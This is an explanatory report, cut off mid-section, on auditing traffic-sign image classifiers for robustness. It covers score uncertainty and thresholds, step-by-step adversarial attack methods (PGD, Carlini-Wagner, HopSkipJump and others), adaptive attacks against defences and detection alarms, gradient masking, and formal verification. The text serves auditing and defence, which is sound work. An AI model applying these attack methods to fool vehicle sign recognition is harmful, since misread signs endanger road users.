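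Requirement 33 calls for an explanation of the model's decisions. The team specified that a decision should depend on the sign's symbol, colour or shape, and used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the areas of an image that most influence the answer. It examined the highlighted areas for 60 random images of each sign type. These areas lay in the centre of the picture, so the team judged the requirement met.

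That test is easy to pass, since a detector's crop already has the sign in the centre. The result makes it unlikely that the network relied on trees or sky in the background, but it does not show whether the network uses the digits or an accidental texture near the middle of the sign. The audited classifier met this requirement and still misclassified almost four-fifths of the attacked images, so an auditor should not accept a good heat map as evidence of resistance to attack.

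### How certain are the failing scores?

A score on 2,580 images is an estimate of how the classifier would do on all images of the same kind. If the images are independent random draws, the usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n images is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For the rain test, p is 0.787 and n is 2,580, which gives a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. The true figure probably lies between 77% and 80%, well below 90%. The attack score of 21% also has a margin of about 1.6 points.

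GTSRB images are not independent, though, since a classifier tends to get pictures of the same sign all right or all wrong. In the extreme case, the sample would consist of complete series of thirty pictures, showing only 86 physical signs, and the classifier would get each series entirely right or entirely wrong. The effective n would then be 86, and the margin would grow to about 8.7 points. Even so, the upper end of the range for rain would be about 87%, and the classifier would still fail.

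A classifier needs 2,323 correct answers out of 2,580 to exceed 90%. With exactly that many, the margin of error is about 1.2 points, so the true accuracy could easily be 89%. For the whole range to lie above 90%, an auditor has to require at least 2,351 correct answers, or 91.1%, and more if the pictures come in series. Requirement 7 does not specify whether the measured score or the lower end of the range must exceed the limit. Somebody has to decide that before the test, because a supplier with 2,330 correct answers will prefer to use the measured score.

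The sample is too small to measure accuracy precisely for a single sign type. The team probably tested 60 images per type, since 2,580 is 43 times 60 and it also used 60 per type for the heat maps. If the classifier reads 54 of 60 stop signs correctly, its accuracy on stop signs is 90% with a margin of about 7.6 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 82% to nearly 98%. If the 60 images show only two or three physical stop signs, the percentage mostly describes those signs.

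### What justifies 90%?

The team's rationale, that 90% is reliable enough for an assistant in German rain, mostly restates the threshold. A proper rationale would connect the share of misread images to what happens in the car. If the car reads each sign once, 90% accuracy means an average of two wrong readings on a wet drive past twenty signs. Most drivers would tolerate two wrong symbols on a display, but wrong target speeds are harder to accept.

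Real systems can photograph a sign many times as the car approaches. Suppose the software takes five pictures and uses the majority result. If each picture has a 10% chance of being misread, independently of the others, the majority is wrong in only about 0.9% of cases. The figure stays at 10% if all five pictures are always right or wrong together. The error rate per sign therefore depends on how errors are linked across pictures as well as on the accuracy per picture, and the team did not measure that link.

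Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the right value depends on the car's operating conditions, its other safeguards and its level of automation. An auditor could use these factors to derive the accuracy needed per image, starting from the number of dangerous misreadings per thousand kilometres that the whole car can tolerate and allowing for the errors that voting or a map would catch. The result might be below 90% for a display with good backup and much higher for a car that sets its own speed, but another person could check it in either case.

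### Rain and attack under one threshold

The team applied the same 90% accuracy threshold to rain and to PGD. This keeps the procedure simple, but it treats random errors like deliberate ones, which an attacker tries to sustain throughout the car's approach. In the voting example, raindrops that differ from picture to picture bring the error rate closer to 0.9%, while a sticker that works from every distance keeps it near 10%. A classifier with 90% accuracy in both tests could therefore be adequate in rain but poor under attack.

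There is a case for instead accepting a lower score under attack, because a wrong speed limit is equally dangerous whatever caused it, and attackers are rare compared with rain. This is reasonable for attacks that need costly equipment at every sign, but much less so for a cheap sticker that anybody can copy.

The threshold also means little until the auditor fixes the strength of the disturbance, because the audited classifier would pass with a small enough perturbation or in light enough rain. Berghoff and colleagues suggest plotting robustness across the full range of disturbance strengths instead of reporting one aggregate score. The plot would show the strength at which the classifier stops meeting the requirement, and whether it fails gradually or suddenly.

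A single rain effect is not really a "worst case", because conditions also combine on the road, and a classifier can cope with each one alone but not with both together. In tests by Berghoff and colleagues, 94.7% of sign images remained robust when shifted, 93.0% when rescaled, and 85.5% when both shifted and rescaled. With a required minimum of 90%, that network would have passed the two separate tests but failed the combined one.

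The wording of Requirement 7 leaves another gap, because the team presented PGD as a specification to use instead of rain. A supplier could specify rain, pass, and satisfy the requirement without testing the classifier against an attack. This made no difference in the trial because the classifier failed under both specifications. A real audit would need separate requirements for weather and attacks, each with its own limit.

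### What an average can hide

Accuracy counts every error equally. If the sample contained 60 images of each type, a classifier that misread every stop sign but made no other mistakes would score 97.7% and pass. It could misread every image of four sign types and still pass, with 90.7%.

The consequences of an error also depend on which sign is mistaken for which. With 43 sign types, there are 1,806 possible confusions. Many are harmless or annoying, such as a display showing a 70 km/h limit as 80. Reading a stop sign as a 100 km/h limit could kill someone. Errors towards caution can also be dangerous, because a car that controls its own speed may brake hard in front of a lorry if it reads a motorway's 100 km/h limit as 30.

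The published results do not break down the 2,028 errors under PGD by type, so they could include hundreds of dangerous confusions or very few. The auditor has to run a targeted attack to learn how easily an attacker can make the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

One remedy is to keep the average and add a minimum for each sign type, plus a much stricter limit on a short list of confusions. Checking the stricter limit takes a lot of data, because even if a test on n independent images produces no case of a given confusion, the auditor can only be 95% confident that its true rate is below roughly 3/n.

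| Images of the sign, no dangerous confusion observed | Rate the auditor can rule out |
|---|---|
| 60 | Above 5% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

Even after sixty clean results, one stop sign in twenty could thus be read as a speed limit. GTSRB cannot provide much more evidence, because its test set averages only about ten physical signs per type. To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need new photographs of about 300 different stop signs. Even one successful targeted attack is informative, because it gives the attacker a working altered image and the supplier something to fix.

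### From the trial to the UN working party

The partners went on to a second project, AIMobilityAudit, which was to run until September 2024, according to the trade website B2B Cyber Security. It aimed to develop concrete test criteria for AI in automated driving. In June 2023, von Twickel listed its tasks: more complex example systems, further requirements, industry-grade products, a check of how well current defences work, and a technical guideline for vehicle approval. Alagarswamy and colleagues had also called for tests with real hardware at test facilities, because only these would show whether the requirements are practicable and meaningful.

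In January 2025, BSI submitted the work to GRVA, the UNECE working party on automated and connected vehicles, as two documents, GRVA-21-27 and GRVA-21-28. Both have the title of BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), and the first is labelled a BSI technical guideline, the form the partners had aimed for since 2022. Neither was a proposal for a rule, and the agenda in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists them under an item on AI in vehicles, where members were to continue exchanging views.

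As the title indicates, the subject is a process for developing requirements and evaluating them in practice. Advisori's *Digital attack surfaces in the car* (2025), a consultancy's article, describes the outcome of AIMobilityAudit in similar terms and adds that significant gaps remain in standards and in verifiable requirements. Such a process suits the variety of systems in cars, since a display and an automated speed control need different limits. However, it does not by itself make results comparable, because two competent auditors could follow the same steps and have sound reasons for choosing different attacks and thresholds for the same classifier.

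UNECE's vehicle forum took up the wider problem two months later, when Britain and Germany proposed a working group on AI. One reason they gave in UNECE's *AI* (2025) was that approval authorities and technical services lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI systems. The forum agreed to set up the group, which was to review existing standards and research, write guidance on good practice, and then consider whether more was needed. The EU's representative emphasised that the group's results should not prejudge whether countries need further steps, such as drafting regulatory requirements.

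By January 2026 the group had made progress on definitions and a collection of use cases, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*. Canada's representative urged experts to work with industry and not to regard regulation as mature yet. In March 2026 the forum revised the group's terms of reference, after members described the original one-year plan as ambitious. Sweden supported the revision but pointed out that someone would eventually have to clarify how approval authorities and technical services should assess the use of AI.

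## How digital attacks search for a misclassification

A digital attack starts from a stored picture of a sign and searches for an altered version, within the perturbation budget, that the classifier misclassifies. Trying every version is impossible. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, each colour value can move up or down by at most 7 of its 255 brightness steps, which gives up to 15 options per value. A 32 by 32 crop has 3,072 values, so the number of permitted images has more than 3,600 digits. Attacks differ mainly in how they choose which of these images to try, which depends on what the attacker can see of the model.

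### One step along the gradient

The loss, L, measures how wrong the classifier is about an image with true label y. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss. An attacker who has the weights keeps them fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to raise the loss. The gradient, ∇L, shows how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, computes the gradient once. It then moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

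x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Values that end up below 0 or above 1 go back to the nearest limit.

The method works because thousands of tiny changes add up. Suppose the loss changes by 0.02 per unit change in each of the 3,072 values, and each value can change by at most 0.03. If every value changes by the full 0.03 in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises by about 1.8. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the loss by about 0.03. This helps explain why a classifier can withstand noise and still fail under attack.

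FGSM is fast, but it is a weak attack because it assumes that the slope stays the same along the whole step. In a real network the slope changes, so the direction calculated at the start can be wrong by the end.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD, the attack in the German audit, replaces the single long step with many short ones and recomputes the gradient each time. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made it a standard test in 2017. With an L-infinity budget, it works as follows:

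1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each value by a small step size, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε away from the original (the projection).
5. Clip any value outside the range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then possibly start again from another random point.

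The table follows four pixel values through one round, with a budget of 0.05 and a step size of 0.02.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Random start | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Gradient | +1.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| After the step | 0.26 | 0.45 | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| After projection | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| After clipping | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

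Pixel A has reached the limit of the perturbation budget, and pixel C has reached the limit of the pixel-value scale. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves A and C in steps of equal length even though their gradients differ. Pixel D does not change because its gradient is zero.

In a targeted attack, the steps lower the loss for the chosen wrong label instead of raising it for the true one. With an L2 budget, each step keeps the gradient's proportions, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it exceeds the budget.

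### Finding the smallest change

PGD with a fixed budget shows only whether the attack succeeded on each image. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) point out that two models can both score 0% on such a test even if one withstands every change just below the budget and the other withstands none. Minimum-distance attacks avoid this problem by searching for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.

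The best-known one, published by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner in 2016, minimises

‖d‖² + c · max(Z_y − Z_other, 0),

where ‖d‖ is the L2 length of the change, Z_y is the classifier's score for the correct sign and Z_other is its highest score for any other sign. The second term disappears once a wrong sign has caught up with the correct one. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too low, the classifier keeps giving the right answer, and if it is too high, the change is larger than necessary. The attack therefore solves the whole problem several times with different values of c.

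A simpler method is to take very short PGD steps and stop as soon as the label changes. Siedel and colleagues tried this with steps of 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The average L-infinity distance was 0.0052 for a normally trained network and 0.0102 for one trained on more varied and noisier pictures. Under the L2 norm, the Carlini-Wagner attack tended to find the smallest changes, but it took about 40 times as long, and short PGD steps still did better on some images. The researchers ran two attacks on each image and kept the smaller distance.

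An auditor can turn such distances into a curve of accuracy against budget, the kind of plot Berghoff and colleagues recommend. But a step of 0.0003 is less than a tenth of the gap between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so if the altered picture has to work outside the attack software, the auditor needs to round its values, save it and test it again.

### AutoAttack

PGD can fail to find a misclassification because the auditor chose a poor step size. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of the auditor's parameter choices. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still gets right, and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

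The first two attacks are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. They use different losses in case one gives a useless gradient. The third is a minimum-distance attack, and the fourth, Square, uses no gradients.

In the standard version, the second and third attacks target the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. Each GTSRB image has 42 wrong labels, so these attacks never target the other 33. This limit is reasonable if the audit counts any misclassification, but testing for a particular dangerous confusion still requires an attack that targets that specific label.

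### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who sees the classifier's scores but not its weights can estimate the gradient by changing each input value slightly up and down and comparing the scores. For 3,072 values, this takes 6,144 queries per gradient. The Square attack usually needs fewer queries. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to an error, and then tries another square.

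HopSkipJump needs only the final label. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and works back towards the original:

1. Repeatedly halve the distance between the misread image and the original until the current image lies just on the wrong side of the boundary between the two answers.
2. Add many small random disturbances there and note which of them produce a wrong label.
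3. Average the disturbances, counting those that produced a right label as negative, to estimate which direction leads away from the correct answer.
4. Jump in that direction, return to step 1, and stop when the queries run out.

The Lamarr Institute's *Priority for safe Machine Learning* describes a digital attack on a GTSRB classifier in which a barely visible change to the image made the network classify a stop sign as a priority-road sign, which gives the driver right of way instead of requiring a stop.

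A third option is to attack a substitute. The attacker trains a similar model, runs PGD on it, and hopes that the altered images also fool the target model. Wang and colleagues relied on such transfer when they tested commercial cars, and the attacks mostly had no effect. A poor result may mean that the target is robust, or only that the substitute was too different from it.

| Attack | Access | Typical cost per image | Audit question |
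|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Weights | 1 gradient | Does even a crude attack work? |
| PGD | Weights | 400 gradients (40 steps, 10 starts) | How often is the classifier right within this budget? |
| Carlini-Wagner | Weights | Often thousands of gradients | How small a change is enough? |
| AutoAttack | Weights | Up to about 1,900 steps and 5,000 queries | Does the result survive several different searches? |
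| Square | Scores | Up to thousands of queries | Can someone who sees the scores fool it? |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Thousands of queries or more | Can someone who sees only the answer fool it? |
| Substitute | None, or some labels | Gradients on the attacker's own model | Does an attack prepared elsewhere work here? |

Using 400 gradients for each of the 2,580 images in the German audit would require about a million in total, which is manageable on a single graphics card. Queries are also quick if the auditor has the classifier as software. If the auditor has only a finished car and shows its camera one picture a second, 10,000 queries for a single image take almost three hours.

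### Why a failed attack proves little

Because a better search might succeed where one attack failed, an attack score is only a bound. Let worst-case accuracy be the share of images that the classifier gets right under every change the budget permits. Then

worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The German audit's 21.40% is thus an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy for that budget. The classifier still fails, because a better attack could only have lowered the score further below the required 90%. If the classifier had scored 95%, the same test would have been much weaker evidence for a pass, because the auditor would have had to assume that no better search exists.

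In the Lamarr Institute's example, HopSkipJump no longer changed the classifier's answer after the defenders added adversarial examples to the training data. Those examples came from a different attack, DeepFool, so the defence carried over from one method to another. But the institute's post doesn't report a longer search or a PGD attack on the new network, and either might have succeeded.

Attacks also fail because of faulty software. *AttackBench* (2024) compares gradient attacks under the same query limit and identifies implementation problems that prevent many of them from finding better solutions or from running at all.

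Even a successful attack needs checking if the altered image lies very close to the boundary. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that some adversarial examples worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding errors. An auditor should save the altered images and run them again on the system under test.

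### Masked gradients and false passes

Some classifiers are easy to fool but give an attacker no useful gradient. Suppose a supplier rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification as a defence. Raising a value from 0.41 to 0.42 then has no effect, because both round to 0.4. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD stays where it started, like pixel D in the table, and the auditor might record 99% accuracy under attack. Yet the rounding makes a pixel at 0.44 more sensitive, because raising its value to 0.46 changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, and the network receives a change of 0.1 instead of 0.02.

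A network's gradients can be useless to an attack even if nobody intended to defend the network. If a classifier is extremely confident, the computer may round its probability for the correct sign to exactly 1, which makes the loss and gradient zero. With random preprocessing, a gradient computed for one random version of the image may be wrong for the next.

False passes of this kind were common in research. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Several checks can expose the problem:

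- **More steps and starts.** Going from 40 steps to 400 should lower the accuracy only slightly. If it keeps falling, the first search was too short.
- **A larger budget.** With an L-infinity budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. If the test set has equal numbers of all 43 sign types, no classifier can then get more than one in 43 right, or 2.3%. A higher score means that the attack is not working.
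- **A black-box cross-check.** Having the weights can't make an attacker worse off. If Square or HopSkipJump breaks images that PGD could not, the gradients are misleading.
- **An adaptive attack.** The auditor studies the defence and designs an attack against it.

An adaptive attack on the rounding defence applies the rounding when it computes the classifier's output but ignores it when it computes the gradient. Against random preprocessing, the attack averages the gradient over many randomly preprocessed versions of the image, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). If the supplier has added an alarm that rejects suspicious images, the attack must cause a misclassification without triggering the alarm.

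The auditor therefore needs to know how the defence works, which a supplier may not want to reveal. The result also depends on the auditor's skill. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. A defended classifier should generally not pass an audit on the basis of standard PGD alone.

The German result looks odd by these standards. The audited network had no special defence, and Siedel and colleagues fooled an undefended network, though on different pictures, with an average change of 0.0052. If the audit's budget of 0.3 was an L-infinity budget on a scale from 0 to 1, a thorough PGD search would probably have left almost no images correctly classified. The network still classified 21% correctly, which suggests that either the search was weak or the budget was measured in some other way.

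### Proving that no attack exists

Formal verification tries to prove that no permitted change to an image alters the classifier's answer, whereas an attack searches for a change that does. The usual method calculates the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and b anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes such ranges through the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct sign is still higher than the highest possible score for any other sign, the classifier is robust for that image and budget.

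The ranges are often too wide. If two neurons both output a, their difference is always zero, but a calculation that treats them separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Better methods track how the neurons' outputs are related. If the result is still inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, such as one where a neuron is active and one where it is not. With n undecided neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, so the worst-case computation for complete methods grows exponentially with the size of the network, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes.

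The share of all test images that the classifier gets right and the verifier proves robust is the certified accuracy. It completes the earlier inequality:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how close the lower and upper bounds on worst-case accuracy can get. The CIFAR-10 networks tested were trained specifically to make proofs easier, and the verifier had up to 1,000 seconds of computing per image. For one network, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, it proved 35.5% of the 10,000 test images robust and ran out of time on 1.3%, so the worst-case accuracy lies between 35.5% and 36.8%. For a wider network with a budget of 2/255, it proved 60.3% robust and left 14.3% undecided, so the range is 60.3% to 74.6%.

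Provability lowers the first network's accuracy on unaltered images to only 57%. Its budget is also much smaller, at about 0.03 rather than 0.3.

Some methods estimate a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example instead of proving one. Siedel and colleagues tested one of these, CLEVER, which samples gradients around an image. With the largest samples they tried, it took over 18 hours for 500 images under the L2 norm. For about 15% of the images, the estimated bound was larger than the distance to an adversarial example they had already found, so an auditor should not accept such an estimate as a certificate.

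### How far verification gets with traffic signs

The annual verification competition includes a benchmark based on GTSRB, with three sign classifiers, three test images for each, and five L-infinity budgets from 1 to 15, presumably in brightness steps out of 255. Each of the 45 cases has a time limit of eight minutes.

| Competition | Cases broken by the best tool | Cases proved robust by any tool | Undecided |
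|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 43 | 0 | 2 |
| 2026 | 36 | 0 | 9 |

The zeros are weaker evidence of the limits of verification than they seem, because no tool can prove that a classifier is robust when it isn't. In 2025, at most two of the 45 cases could have been robust. At the smallest budget, at least seven of the nine images must have been broken, so a change of one brightness step per value was enough to cause a misclassification, provided that the classifiers read the original images correctly. For 2026, the organisers had changed how they check adversarial examples, and the best tool left more cases open, so the result does not mean that the classifiers improved.

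These classifiers are also binary networks, an unusual design that saves memory and energy by restricting weights or the signals between layers to +1 and −1. A function that jumps from −1 to +1 is flat everywhere else, so it masks gradients just as rounding does. Two of the 2026 tools, SuperSimple and n2v, search for adversarial examples with PGD. Their teams entered them for all benchmarks, but neither solved any of the sign cases, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found adversarial examples in 36. Masked gradients could explain this, but so could technical incompatibility. Either way, an auditor using only those two tools would have found nothing wrong with the classifiers.

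Vibecheck, which came second overall, broke 22 of the 45. Two researchers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so a capable verifier no longer takes a specialised team years to build.

Research that needs provable guarantees often uses small sign classifiers. The one in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has two convolutional layers and, based on its published dimensions, about 273,000 parameters, while the ResNet-18 in the German audit has around 11 million. Proofs can also be possible for much larger networks. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of these cases allowed changes to only a single pixel.

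A proof that a classifier's answer is stable does not show that the answer is correct. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, found that requiring a modest proven margin removed about 75% of a classifier's wrong answers and only about 11% of its right ones, so verification is a useful filter for ordinary mistakes. But the remaining quarter of the wrong answers were provably stable. The researchers also showed that verification can certify images that look nothing like the training data, which means it could certify a sign classifier's reading of an advertising poster.

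Verifiers also contain bugs. The 2025 competition included 50 cases with hidden adversarial examples that PGD has trouble finding, and two tools wrongly reported proofs of robustness for 12 and 18 of them. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that an attacker can exploit errors in earlier certification programs, and wrote a certifier whose code they proved correct. An auditor can check an adversarial example by running the classifier once, but must still trust the software of most verifiers. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require every tool to supply a proof of robustness that others can check.

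## How budget and other settings change the result

The label "PGD with a budget of 0.3" omits most of the settings of the German audit's attack. To repeat the attack, another laboratory would have to choose the norm, pixel scale, number of steps, step size, loss, image size and which errors to count. Some of these choices change the score by a point or two and others by more than fifty points, so the same classifier can pass one "PGD 0.3" test and fail another.

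### What 0.3 can mean

With an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack can change each colour value by up to 0.3 × 255 = 76.5 brightness levels. A mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 52 to 204.

With an L2 budget of 0.3, an attack can change all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image by 0.3/√3072 = 0.0054 each, or about 1.4 levels on the 0–255 scale. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same budget allows only about 0.2 levels each. The attack could instead change a single value by 76.5 levels, but then it could change nothing else.

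The budget's scale matters as much as its norm. If the auditor applies the budget after normalisation, which divides each pixel value by a standard deviation s, a change of 0.3 corresponds to 0.3 × s on the original scale from 0 to 1. That is about 38 levels on the 0–255 scale with s = 0.5, and about 17 with s = 0.225, which is close to the usual setting for networks pre-trained on the ImageNet photo collection.

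| Reading of "0.3" | Change per colour value, in levels |
|---|---|
| L-infinity, scale 0 to 1 | Up to 76.5 |
| L-infinity, after dividing by 0.5 | Up to 38 |
| L-infinity, after dividing by 0.225 | Up to 17 |
| L2, 32 by 32 pixels, spread evenly | 1.4 |
| L-infinity, scale 0 to 255 | Up to 0.3 |
| L2, 224 by 224 pixels, spread evenly | 0.2 |

None of these readings fits the audit's 21% neatly. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) includes tests of an ordinary classifier for American signs, at 32 by 32 pixels, against 20 steps of PGD. That classifier got 24.65% of the images right with an L-infinity budget of 8 levels and 5.14% with 16, so its accuracy would have fallen to 21% a little above 8 levels, well short of 17, 38 or 76.5. With an L2 budget of 0.5, presumably on the scale from 0 to 1, it got 61.67% right, and its accuracy would have been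 higher with a budget of 0.3. The audited ResNet-18 may be more fragile than this small network, so the L2 reading remains possible. A large L-infinity budget also remains possible if the attack's search was poor.

Normalisation can spoil a test if the attack software clips pixel values to the wrong range. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.5 gives values from −1 to 1. If the software then clips them to between 0 and 1, it turns every value darker than mid-grey into mid-grey, and the classifier makes errors that have nothing to do with the attack. An auditor can catch this by running the attack with a budget of zero, which should reproduce the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images exactly.

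### A customary value for handwritten digits

Researchers use 0.3 as a standard budget for attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits, not traffic signs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper that established PGD, came with a public challenge to attack its network for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of such digits. The rules of the *mnist challenge* allow an attacker to change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

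Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that papers typically test MNIST with a budget of 0.1 or 0.3 and CIFAR-10's colour images with 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. They knew of no published reasons for these values. Their own comparison includes a German traffic-sign model trained against a budget of 4/255, and *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) used 8/255 for another. A budget of 0.3 is about 19 times 4/255 and almost 10 times 8/255.

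Larger changes are reasonable for digits because digit images have high contrast. The ink in an MNIST image is close to 1 and the background close to 0. After an attack with a budget of 0.3, the ink is still at 0.7 or more and the background at 0.3 or less, so a person can read the digit and a cut-off at 0.5 recovers it. Traffic signs photographed in shade have much less contrast. If the numerals on a speed limit sign have a value of 0.2 and the area around them 0.5, an attack can set both to 0.35 with half of that budget. The number then disappears, so a wrong classification is not evidence of a weakness in the classifier.

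The same nominal budget reduced accuracy far more for a traffic-sign classifier than for a digit classifier. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), the accuracy of an undefended digit classifier fell from 98.63% to 93.90% under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.05. At 0.30, its accuracy was 0.41%. Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, tested a classifier for 47 types of American sign with a nominal budget of 0.05, and its accuracy fell from 84.93% to 12.40%. They normalised their images and do not state on which scale the budget applies. If it applies after division by 0.5, the actual change to the signs was half as large, which makes the contrast with the digits sharper.

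Settings may also come from software defaults. In the security tools for MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, a defence that trains on PGD examples has a default budget of 0.3, with five steps of 0.1. The attack library Torchattacks defaults to a budget of 8/255, with ten steps of 2/255. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* has no default for the budget, step size or number of steps, so the user has to supply all three. This suits an audit best, because nobody can inherit a setting without noticing.

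None of this explains the number used in the German audit. Alagarswamy and colleagues cite the PGD paper for the attack but do not give a reason for the number or name the software.

### Steps and starting points

PGD can move a pixel value away from its starting point by at most the step size multiplied by the number of steps. With ten steps of 0.01, an attack that starts from the original image can change each value by at most 0.1. This is only a third of a budget of 0.3, so raising the budget further does not change the result.

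The sign tests by Tadessa and colleagues appear to have run into this limit. They used ten steps of 0.02, which add up to at most 0.2, and accuracy was 4.21% at budgets of both 0.20 and 0.30. If the attack started from the original image each time, the two tests were identical. This made little difference here because the classifier had already failed at 0.20, but a more robust classifier could pass at 0.30 without being tested beyond 0.20.

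A random start makes such a mistake harder to see. Suppose an auditor uses Torchattacks, raises the budget to 0.3 and leaves the other defaults alone. The attack first shifts every value at random by up to 0.3 in either direction. Its ten steps can then move each value by only 20/255, or about 0.078. Even if the gradient always points the same way, only about 63% of the values end up on the side that raises the loss, whereas all of them would if the steps could cover the whole budget. Most of the difference between the finished image and the original is random noise, but it reaches almost 0.3 in places, so the attack appears to have used its budget.

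The settings in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) avoid both problems. For budgets of 0.03 and 0.05, the ten steps add up to twice the budget, so a value can cross the whole permitted range. At 0.03, this attack lowered the accuracy of three GTSRB classifiers by between 40 and 48 points, while FGSM, which takes a single step, lowered it by only about one point each. The FGSM software is worth checking, since a one-step attack usually does more harm than this. In tests by Tadessa and colleagues, one step did substantial harm, but even with a budget of 0.60 it left 7.29% of the signs correctly classified, more than the 5.19% left by ten steps at 0.10.

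Extra attack steps matter most when the search is hard. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks*, going from 7 to 20 steps lowered the ordinary sign classifier's accuracy from 90.24% to 89.54% at a budget of 2 levels, and from 33.80% to 24.65% at 8 levels. The accuracy of a network trained on images attacked with a budget of 16 levels fell from 64.02% to 54.01% at that same budget. An auditor with a 60% threshold would have passed this network using the 7-step attack and failed it using the 20-step attack.

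Restarting the attack from other random points can also lower the measured accuracy, depending on how the auditor combines the runs. Suppose that, of 100 images, 60 are misclassified from every starting point, 20 are never misclassified, and 20 are misclassified from one starting point in five. A single run leaves 36 images correctly classified on average. Over ten runs, only about two of the last 20 will be classified correctly every time, so an auditor who requires an image to be correct in all ten runs gets an accuracy of about 22%. Averaging the ten runs still gives 36%. The first method is the right one for a security test because an attacker needs only one version that works.

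### Loss and target

Most PGD software maximises cross-entropy, the loss also commonly used for training, but this can overstate the robustness of defended networks. The AutoAttack paper, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), gives an example from CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. One defended network kept 64.42% accuracy under a version of PGD with cross-entropy, but only 37.29% under a version with a different loss and specific wrong labels as targets. All four AutoAttack methods together reduced its accuracy to 36.64%, although the network's developers had reported 60.6%. The model, images and budget were the same in every case.

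For another network, the developers had reported 32.32% accuracy under attack, but the combined attacks reduced it to 0.28%. The cross-entropy attack alone reduced it to 8.16%, exposing most of the overestimate. Changing the attack can therefore matter as much as a large change of budget.

The choice of target can change a result even with a perfect search. Suppose that the smallest changes that make a classifier misread one stop sign are as follows (the figures are invented):

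| Wrong label | Smallest change, in levels |
|---|---|
| Give way | 3 |
| Priority road | 5 |
| 30 km/h | 12 |
| 100 km/h | 20 |

With a budget of 8 levels, an untargeted attack succeeds, an attack that targets one of these four labels at random succeeds half of the time, and an attack that targets 100 km/h fails. If an audit report gives only "a targeted attack success rate", readers can't tell whether it is the average over random labels, the rate for the easiest label or the rate for the most dangerous one. The auditor has to list the dangerous labels before seeing the results.

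### Rounding to ordinary image files

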